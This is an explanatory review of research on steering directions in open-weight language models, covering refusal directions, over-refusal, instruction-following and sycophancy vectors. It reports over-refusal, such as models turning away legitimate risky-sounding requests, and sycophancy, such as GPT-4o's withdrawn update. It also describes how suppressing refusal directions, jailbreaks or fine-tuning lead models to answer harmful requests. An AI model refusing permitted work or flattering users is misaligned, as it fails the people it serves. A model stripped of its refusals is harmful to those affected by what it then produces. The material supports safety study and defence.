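# Directions that make open-weight language models more compliant, and their dual-use risk

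## Open-weight models, refusals and directions

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually train such a model to do what users ask but refuse harmful requests, and these two aims are in tension. Researchers have found that behaviours like these often correspond to a direction in the model's internal state, and that shifting the state along that direction strengthens or weakens the behaviour. Developers can use this method to make a model more obedient with little computing power, but the same shift might also make the model obey harmful requests.

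The dual-use risk is most pressing for open-weight models, because directly changing a model's internal state requires access to it, and publishing the weights gives everyone that access.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the lists into probabilities for the next token. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of axes, and a direction is a line through that space along which some property varies, such as the language of the text or how dangerous a request sounds.

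Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting one average of a model's activations from another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations within each set, and took the difference as the refusal direction. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, did the same with pairs of requests. One request might ask for facts about Lionel Messi, and the other for the same facts formatted as JSON, a standard data format. The average change in activations across the pairs is an instruction vector.

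Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (3, 3) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 3). Two harmless requests give (0, 2) and (2, 2), which average to (1, 2). The difference is v = (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1).

Steering means adding such a vector while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets how strongly to steer and in which direction. If a new harmless request has h = (1, 3), setting α = 1 moves the activation to (4, 4), close to the harmful average, and the model should now tend to refuse. Arditi and colleagues got a model to refuse, on safety grounds, to list the benefits of yoga. If a harmful request has h = (5, 4), setting α = −1 moves the activation to (2, 3), close to the harmless average. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the old behaviour returns once it stops. In *From Weights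 to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) count this reversibility as a main difference from fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights.

Values of α, the steering strength, are not comparable across papers. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps the vector at the length computed from the data, while Stolfo and colleagues first scale theirs to length one and then choose a multiplier. An α of 2 can therefore steer a model much more strongly in one study than in another.

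Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the refusal direction is still (3, 1) and someone has a vector for helpfulness. If that vector is (−1, 3), the similarity is 0, and adding it doesn't move the activation along the refusal direction. If it is (−1, 1), the similarity is about −0.45, and every push towards helpfulness also moves the activation towards the harmless side. This may weaken refusals even if nobody intended it. The calculation only gives the change in the activation. Later layers transform the activation in ways that are not simple addition, so someone still has to test what the model writes.

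A difference of averages picks up everything that separates the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are also blunter or longer, the vector will reflect those differences too. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) cites earlier findings that features are entangled in this way, and that steering works on some inputs and fails on others. Ostermann and colleagues reply that steering needs only approximately linear structure to be useful. That seems right for someone who wants a working tool, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether two directions overlap, since part of the overlap may come from the prompts.

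### How models learn to refuse, and what it costs

In the simplest form of refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and mix these pairs into the ordinary training examples. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

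Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes refusal training in unusual detail for an open-weight model. The company rewarded Beam for answering harmless requests and for refusing harmful ones or steering them to a safer goal, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During reinforcement learning, the refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Merging the safety-trained model with one trained for capability later lowered the refusal rate by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. The released model answers 87.7% of clearly harmless requests on sensitive subjects and turns away 94.7% of clearly harmful ones. Among borderline requests, it answers 70.8% of the permissible ones and turns away 83.4% of the harmful ones.

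Beam fails to help with almost three in ten legitimate requests that only sound risky. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, illustrate the resemblance with "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" The training pairs seem to cause the problem. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that a model learns to associate refusal with all the wording in the harmful examples, including the innocent parts. Kim and Kim found that stock refusal phrases make the problem worse, and that training only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals at a comparable level of safety.

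Refusals don't matter much to users in everyday traffic. Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 ordinary chat prompts. They mainly affect people with sensitive questions. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, and asked them to rate real refusals from extremely harmful (1) to extremely helpful (7). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, close to neutral, even though the cases came from news stories and forum posts that lean towards complaints. Participants rated the effects of a refusal lower for the hours just after it than for the long run. For some requests, refusing looks plainly wrong. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports how often models help users get round unjust or absurd rules. When an illegitimate authority had imposed the rule, Grok-4 helped in 70.3% of cases and two versions of GPT-5.4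 helped in only 7.0%.

Developers therefore have good reason to want more compliance, and some now train for it directly. The method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model on harmless prompts both for answering helpfully and for not refusing. OpenAI has gone further and moved away from the choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused the same question in blunter wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead multiplied an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score, so an unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is.

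*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models, mostly older ones, and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.70% and gave unsafe answers to 11.70%. A developer can evidently do well or badly on both measures. But the study compared finished models, so it doesn't show what happens when someone changes a single model. Beam's training figures show the two rates moving together in that case.

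### Three things called compliance

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "compliance", which covers at least three behaviours.

Stolfo and colleagues study how models follow constraints, such as answering in JSON, staying under a set number of sentences, or leaving out a given word. A short program can usually check the result. Work on over-refusal concerns whether a model answers harmless requests at all. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which the company withdrew after outside testers found it excessively sycophantic and liable to encourage self-harm.

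Constraint-following, willingness and sycophancy can easily occur separately. A model can refuse a request for malware in valid JSON, following the format constraint without being willing to help. It can also be willing without being sycophantic, as when it answers a nervous question about drug doses and tells the user that their assumption is wrong. None of the three is by definition compliance with harmful requests, so researchers need to test separately whether strengthening each one also increases harmful compliance. We therefore know little about a compliance direction, meaning any direction that makes a model readier to do what someone asks, until we know which prompts the researchers contrasted to get it.

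### What changes when the weights are public

According to *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, users reach a closed model only through the developer's interface. The developer can update or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o, which OpenAI was able to roll back, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b from the machines that already hold a copy.

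The developer also cannot monitor what people do with those copies or keep a filter in front of them. Losing the filter matters because, in a hosted service, an apparent refusal can come from a separate program that blocks the request, from the model itself, or from a check on the finished answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on one set of harmless but risky-sounding prompts, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the filter accounted for almost three quarters of the apparent refusals. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, but anyone running the model can switch it off, leaving only the model's own trained refusal.

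Users can weaken a model's refusals by accident or on purpose. A clinic might download a model, find that it refuses to answer questions about overdoses, and adjust it to be more helpful. The staff want the safeguards but may weaken them without noticing. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that even seemingly benign fine-tuning data can have this effect. Other users want the safeguards gone and will keep trying until they succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects many users to lack the skill or incentive for this and names highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. Even if few people do it, one person can modify a model and pass the result on to many others, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

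This distinction affects how much a finding about directions matters. A helpfulness vector that slightly erodes refusals is of little use to someone who intends harm, because more direct methods exist. For the clinic, that erosion is the danger, because the staff measured helpfulness, saw it improve, and had no reason to test anything else.

### Counting harmful answers

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but studies of steering use the same measure.

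It is hard to decide whether an answer counts as a refusal or as compliance. The easiest method is to search the answer for phrases like "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues did this but noted that it cannot distinguish a harmful answer from an incoherent one, which is a problem because steering can make the output incoherent. They therefore added a judge, a second model that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Most researchers now use judges because reading thousands of answers by hand takes too long.

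Judge models are good at recognising refusals and much worse at recognising harm. Reflection AI's judge agreed with human annotators on 91.5% of 600 responses, but it only had to say whether the model had refused, answered or done something else. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models grade the same answers, their scores correlated almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but only weakly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). One judge put the harmful compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

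*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with more than 6,400 human labels on answers to adversarial prompts and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. People labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result describes hard cases, without the easy refusals. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of answers it flags as harmful that actually are. For example, a reported success rate of 80% would become 40% at a precision of one half.

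False alarms may be more common than misses. In a check of 500 responses from models that take spoken input, *SARSteer* (2025) reports 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative, and the topic had triggered the false alarm. When the same judge grades a model before and after steering, such errors cancel only if steering doesn't change the style of the answers. A vector that makes a model chattier or more accommodating could raise the measured rate without producing more harmful answers.

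## What the refusal direction represents

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, kept the one with the best effect on refusal, and intervened on it while the model ran. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Suppressing the direction lowered refusal rates and led the models to give unsafe answers, and a lasting change to the weights had the same effect. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

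That finding is about behaviour and leaves open what the direction represents. The models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect how dangerous a request is, the model's decision to decline, or some of both.

In the earlier example with two numbers, the refusal direction was (3, 1). Suppose the first number tracks how harmful a request looks to the model, and the second tracks how close the model is to refusing. The direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the harm axis and only 0.32 with the refusal axis. Adding it would still produce refusals, because it raises the second number a little and later layers may turn a high first number into a refusal. So someone could steer refusal with a vector that mostly represents harm.

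### Learning from the model's mistakes

Models sometimes refuse harmless prompts and answer harmful ones, and researchers can use these mistakes to pull harm and refusal apart. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sorted prompts into four groups, according to whether the prompt was harmful and whether the model refused it. The usual refusal direction runs from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones, and it splits into two steps:

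refused harmful − answered harmless = (refused harmful − refused harmless) + (refused harmless − answered harmless)

The first step changes whether the prompts are harmful while the model keeps refusing, and the second changes whether the model refuses while the prompts stay harmless. If the usual direction mainly represented refusal, it should resemble the second step.

From experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual refusal direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and is not a general axis of refusal. They computed a reference direction from 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 harmless prompts that it answered, then recomputed it 100 times from random samples of 32 prompts per group. The recomputed directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference, so even small samples recover it. Directions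 from answered to refused harmless prompts had an average similarity of only 0.10 with the reference. When the reference also came from just 32 prompts per group, the two averages were 0.90 and 0.21.

This explanation is plausible but probably too simple. The refused-harmless direction is hard to estimate consistently. Joad and colleagues built another version of it from 23 refused harmless prompts in a different test set. Versions from the main pool had a similarity of only 0.15 to this new one, while the usual direction had a similarity of 0.53 to it. Because versions of the refused-harmless direction differ this much, it will look unrelated to many other directions.

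Harmful prompts that models answer also provide evidence that the usual direction does not represent harm alone. Subtracting activations on these prompts from activations on refused harmful prompts holds harm fixed and varies refusal. The resulting direction had a similarity of 0.47 with the usual direction in one comparison and 0.68 in another, but the similarity should be near zero if the usual direction represented only harm. Some of this similarity may arise because the refused prompts were more blatantly harmful than the answered ones. Still, the usual direction probably represents both harm and refusal, with harm as the larger part.

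### Real harm and alarming words

Since over-refusal often comes from alarming wording, the refused-harmless direction may represent vocabulary as well as refusal. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, separated real harm from alarming words with four sets of 120 prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of harmful prompts, with or without alarming words. It refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words and 8% of those without. Kwon then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each factor shifts the log-odds of refusal. The coefficient was 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for alarming words.

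The order of these coefficients is more trustworthy than their sizes. Because the model refused every harmful prompt, the data put no upper limit on the effect of harm. Kwon also treats the estimated effect of alarming words as an upper bound, since the two harmless sets came from different sources and differed in style as well as vocabulary. A rerun on SmolLM2-1.7B avoided the first problem because that model refuses less. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with trigger words, 59% of harmful prompts without them, and 12% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. The coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for words. Both models were small, but harm mattered much more than vocabulary in both.

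Kwon had earlier measured a similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction on a set of prompts designed to provoke over-refusal. Kwon took this to mean that refusal depends on a separate feature from harm, but withdrew that reading after the experiment with four sets. The refused harmless prompts contained many alarming words, so the "refusal direction" was partly a direction for alarming words. The same problem may well affect the 0.10 that Joad and colleagues report.

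### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. In a chat model's input, a few formatting tokens follow the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. They compared the activations at the user's last token with those at the last formatting token, and checked where the activations for prompts the model had handled wrongly fell at each position.

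At the last token of the user's message, the models' representations of harmful prompts that they went on to answer were close to those of other harmful prompts. At the last formatting token, the representations of the same prompts were close to those of harmless prompts that the models answered. Harmless prompts that the models refused shifted the opposite way, from near other harmless prompts to near refused harmful ones. The models thus seem to encode harmfulness first and refusal a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction, taken from the earlier position, had a similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction.

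This is hard to reconcile with the four-group comparison. Joad and colleagues took their activations just before the answer begins, which is roughly where Zhao and colleagues saw refused harmless prompts cluster with refused harmful ones. If the same clustering occurred in Gemma 2, the difference between answered and refused harmless prompts should have pointed largely along the usual direction, but it hardly did. Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, so differences between the models may explain the mismatch.

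Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so measuring refusal rates isn't enough to distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore described a request to the model, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request and that the refusal direction generally doesn't.

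The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a vector that merely triggered refusals would not make a model answer "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is itself a refusal word. Zhao and colleagues' other example is a request about making a bomb, where the model normally answers "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". The vector seems to push towards "No" whatever the request, so the cake example can't show that it left the model's judgement of harm unchanged. When a reader raised a related objection under the researchers' online post about the paper, one of the researchers replied that the direction may work superficially, by eliciting refusal words, and may not amount to a true decision to decline.

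Other results from Zhao and colleagues don't depend on that test. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also barely changed the harmfulness signal. In both cases, the model answered requests that its activations still marked as harmful.

### What cosine similarity leaves out

Everything so far assumes that there is one refusal direction to interpret. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did not start from averages. They used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal and disturb other behaviour as little as possible, and they found whole regions of them. Each region is a cone, made up of all the sums

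λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. Adding any direction in the cone makes refusal more likely, and suppressing it makes refusal less likely. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found is therefore one of many that work.

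The usual refusal direction, calculated as a difference in averages, also seems to include something that affects truthfulness and that refusal doesn't need. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed this direction in Gemma 2 2B, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 55.8 to 47.8. When they instead suppressed a direction found by optimisation, the score fell only to 51.4.

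Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one. Within a single layer, suppressing either direction leaves the other unchanged, but when they suppressed each in turn, the other weakened in later layers. A cosine similarity of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that pushing along one direction will leave the other unchanged.

They propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if suppressing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that came close to this standard, and suppressing these together in Gemma 2 2B weakened refusal more than suppressing just one. This suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism. However, they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, generated with the usual refusal direction,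 and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Different directions can also have the same effect. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unanswerable questions, and of requests that treat the model as a person. Most pairs of directions had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero. Yet strongly steering Gemma 2 9B along any one of them made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Its explanation depended on the direction. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it had no body when steered towards one kind of refusal, and that stealing was wrong when steered towards another.

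To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features out of thousands. They listed the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal, and almost 900 features appeared on all 11 lists. Some of this overlap may arise because most of the 11 contrasts used the same pool of harmless prompts. But steering with a few of the top features also produced refusals, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

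A low similarity can therefore mislead as much as a high one that comes from similar prompts. Geometry helps researchers decide what to test, but they have to intervene on a direction to learn what it does.

### Refusing out of ignorance

If the usual refusal direction represented only harm, it should have little in common with refusals unrelated to harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using 213 sets of four prompts. A typical set might include one request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, which the model cannot know, and another for a real person's private number. Each was paired with a nearly identical prompt that the model should answer. Subtracting these partners removes much of the topic and wording that confounds other comparisons.

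The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across three models and a further-trained version of each, which is good evidence for a general refusal component. The close matching may explain why these figures are higher than most that Joad and colleagues found between kinds of refusal.

A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from activations also separated knowledge refusals from the prompts paired with them, with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The different grounds for refusing became sharply distinguishable only in the last layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first selects refusal and then the specific reason. They kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the pattern may be less clear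 for borderline requests.

### Models that reason before answering

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it draws on for its answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steered it away from refusal under different conditions.

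| Steering | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| On | Removed | 70% |
| On | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Off | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

When its original reasoning was left in place, the model usually kept refusing despite steering, presumably because that reasoning already argued for refusal. When steering could also change the reasoning, the model almost always complied. With the altered reasoning still in place, it answered nearly half of the requests even after steering stopped.

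Yang and colleagues conclude that activations and the chain of thought jointly maintain refusal. The 39%, 94% and 48% figures support this fairly well. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because removing the reasoning may weaken refusals even without steering, and the main comparison has no run that tests this. The study covers one fairly small model. Its automatic judge agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test responses, so small differences mean little.

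A compliance direction, such as a helpfulness vector, might look safe in a test that holds the model's reasoning fixed but still do damage in normal use, where the vector also influences the reasoning the model writes.

### Losing recognition or losing the refusal

Steering a model along a compliance direction could increase harmful compliance in two ways. It might make the model represent harmful requests as harmless, or it might only stop the model from refusing, while the activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The attack success rate would rise in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers would also have to measure the harmfulness signal during steering, or ask the steered model whether the request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did.

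If a model still recognizes harmful requests after its refusals have been weakened, a safeguard can use that recognition. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that flags unsafe requests using the model's harmfulness signal. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. Latent Guard also kept working after the model was fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. A clinic that accidentally weakened its model's refusals could use such a detector to catch harmful requests that the model no longer declines.

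Another option is to repair the link between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together and aims to make models safer without reducing their general abilities. It targets jailbreaks, which it describes as suppressing both signals before the model starts to answer. Zhao and colleagues had found that some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so how much a jailbreak weakens that signal probably depends on the attack.

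If the compliance direction stops the model from recognizing harmful requests, a detector that uses the same signal will probably miss them too. The operator would then need a separate filter that reads only the text, or a different vector that leaves the harmfulness signal in place. Unlike these optional detectors and filters, a repair to the weights is included in every copy of the model, although anyone who downloads a copy can retrain it.

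## Whether sycophancy and instruction-following share that direction

Most of the evidence suggests that models do not have one general compliance direction running from refusal to obedience. If they did, any vector that made a model keep to a format or agree with its user would also make it readier to answer harmful requests. On close study, the directions for following instructions, agreeing with users and flattering them tend to turn out to be separate. They do share some parts, though, and two quite separate directions can both change whether a model refuses.

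### What instruction vectors contain

Stolfo and colleagues tested their instruction vectors for format rules on four small models. When the prompt didn't mention the rule, the models satisfied it by accident about 10% of the time, and adding the vector raised this to about 30%. When the prompt did state the rule, the models followed it 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and the vector clearly helped only two of the four. A vector is a poor substitute for a written instruction, but it can reinforce one. Vectors also suit qualities that come in degrees, such as length. As the researchers increased the strength of a brevity vector, Phi-3's outline of a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23. Vectors computed on a chat model also worked in the base model, the version without instruction training.

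Stolfo and colleagues checked which tokens each instruction vector makes more likely. The vector for JSON raises the probability of "{" and "json", and the vector for answering in Urdu raises the probability of "Islam" and "Pakistan". The vector for leaving out a given word made that word more likely, so the researchers had to subtract the vector for including the word instead. If the vector for leaving out a word had represented readiness to obey, adding it would have worked. Instruction vectors seem to represent mostly what the instruction is about, so there is no obvious reason why a JSON vector would weaken refusals.

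Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for something closer to a general compliance direction. They compared a model's internal state on prompts where it went on to follow the instruction with its state on prompts where it failed. The direction they found predicts success before the model has written anything, and shifting the state along it improved success a little. It also worked on new tasks, but not on new types of instruction. For example, a direction found from length limits would be little help in predicting whether the model will obey an instruction to leave out a word. They also found that the direction had more to do with how the prompt was phrased than with how hard the task was. If models had a single dimension for willingness to follow instructions, this comparison should have revealed it.

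*Weight Patching* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the model components used in six instruction-following tasks. In each task, attention heads, which move information between token positions, mostly gather and route the instruction, while neurons mostly store it and carry it out. But the tasks share only some of these heads and neurons. When the researchers restored 2,000 neurons they had located using one task, performance usually recovered most on that task. Models apparently follow different instructions in a similar way, without a single mechanism that controls them all.

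### Steering without a fixed vector

Some newer methods don't use a fixed vector for each instruction. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) instead increase the model's attention to the words of whatever instruction it is given. Average accuracy across their benchmarks rose from 70.0% to 76.5%.

Kang and Kim are mainly concerned with oversteering, where a model follows the instruction but does worse at everything else. One of the tests used maths problems with a format rule. Without steering, the model kept to the format 79.2% of the time and solved 82.7% of the problems. PASTA, an older attention method, raised format compliance to 99.2% but cut accuracy to 48.1%. Kang and Kim's method reached 99.1% and 86.9%, because it accepts a steered token only if that token is also reasonably likely without steering. PASTA's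 result shows that a model can get better at one part of a request while getting much worse at another, so even "following instructions" is hard to treat as a single quantity.

*DIAL* (2026) describes a way to control how strongly a model follows any written instruction. It starts from the probabilities that the model gives the next token without the instruction (p₀) and with it (p₁), and combines them:

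pₐ ∝ p₀^(1−a) × p₁^a

At a = 1, this is ordinary prompting. Higher values exaggerate the difference that the instruction makes. Suppose a user asks whether to buy a stock, and the prompt includes an instruction not to give investment advice. The first word is either "No" or "Yes", and the probability of "No" is 0.1 without the instruction and 0.2 with it. At a = 2, the weights are 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4 for "No" and 0.8²/0.9 ≈ 0.71 for "Yes". After rescaling the weights to add up to one, the probability of "No" is 0.36.

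Computing both sets of probabilities for every token is slow, so the researchers trained a small add-on network to approximate the result by shifting the model's activations. One network handles all 98,625 instructions in their dataset, but it computes a new direction for each instruction and each token. This is some evidence that a single direction wouldn't be enough, although the researchers also had practical reasons for the design.

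*DIAL* uses the investment example to illustrate what companies might do with the method. As the model follows the instruction more closely, it becomes less willing to advise the user. This increase in refusal fits poorly with the idea of a single axis running from refusal to obedience. The effect depends on what the instruction says, and even instructions unrelated to safety can lower refusal.

### Agreement, praise and motive

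Sycophancy also seems to have several parts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, even though it gives the right answer when asked neutrally, the agreement is sycophantic. Agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement. Praise, such as calling the user brilliant, can accompany either kind.

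In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The model seems to represent the two kinds of agreement almost identically at first and separately in later layers. Steering along the sycophantic agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and the more affected of the other two behaviours, genuine agreement and praise, by only 1.0.

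The steering result is only weak evidence that the two directions are separate. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering towards agreement in general could hardly have raised genuine agreement, and steering away from it could hardly have lowered sycophantic agreement, so a shared direction could have produced similar figures. The two directions may also differ partly because the model represents true and false claims differently, since sycophantic agreement always involves a false claim and genuine agreement a true one.

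A harder test, using questions about common misconceptions, left more room for change because the model initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Steering along the sycophantic agreement direction changed this behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. The ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) provides better evidence because it measured agreement with correct factual claims as well as sycophantic agreement. As the researchers steered harder against sycophancy, sycophantic agreement fell steeply, while agreement with correct claims stayed above 70%. The activations for the two kinds of agreement also occupied largely different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the steering vector overlapped with both subspaces almost equally, so the geometry alone would have wrongly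 suggested that steering would reduce both kinds of agreement by similar amounts.

Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole, even if these behaviours are separate, because a vector computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mix. A "friendliness" vector computed from warm, flattering and compliant answers could easily increase all three traits, and somewhat weaken refusal if the examples included answers to risky requests.

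Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive. They told a Gemma 2 model to behave like someone who wants harmony, wants approval, or fears conflict, and tested each persona in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the answers identified the persona with 57.8% accuracy. Inside the model, the three personas were perfectly separable from layer 14 onward.

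Layer 14 was the earliest layer the researchers recorded, so the distinction may appear in an earlier layer. Perfect separation is unsurprising when each persona has its own prompt, because the prompts alone would make the activations differ. The researchers therefore removed the persona prompts and let the situation suggest the motive, and a classifier still reached 96.7% accuracy on the activations. However, the classifier may have learned to recognise kinds of situation rather than kinds of sycophancy.

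Jain and colleagues also found that all three modes shared a dominant sycophancy direction, differed only in smaller components, and used mostly the same attention heads. Adding a few of the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, but adding those for conflict avoidance reproduced only 40%. Removing such directions from a sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7%, so the model has other ways to produce the behaviour, and a vector that induces sycophancy may not be much use for suppressing it.

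### The case for a shared subspace

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, argue that different kinds of compliance share a common basis. They pressed models to accept a false answer, using either one authoritative user or three other agents that all agreed on it. Across 15 models, those that gave in more often to the user also gave in more often to the group. In the three models whose activations they examined, both kinds of pressure shifted those activations in similar directions, which they call a "compliance subspace". Both kinds of prompt push a false answer, so part of the similarity may come from that answer rather than from compliance.

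They also propose a rule for when a model gives in. L is the raw score that a model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities:

S = L(false answer, under pressure) − L(false answer, neutral prompt)

I = L(true answer, neutral prompt) − L(false answer, neutral prompt)

S measures the push from social pressure, and I measures how strongly the model preferred the truth to begin with. The model should give in when S > I. But the last term is the same in both lines, so the rule reduces to

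L(false answer, under pressure) > L(true answer, neutral prompt)

If pressure doesn't change the true answer's score, the rule is just that the model picks the answer with the higher score. That would be true of almost any model, whether or not it had a shared mechanism for compliance.

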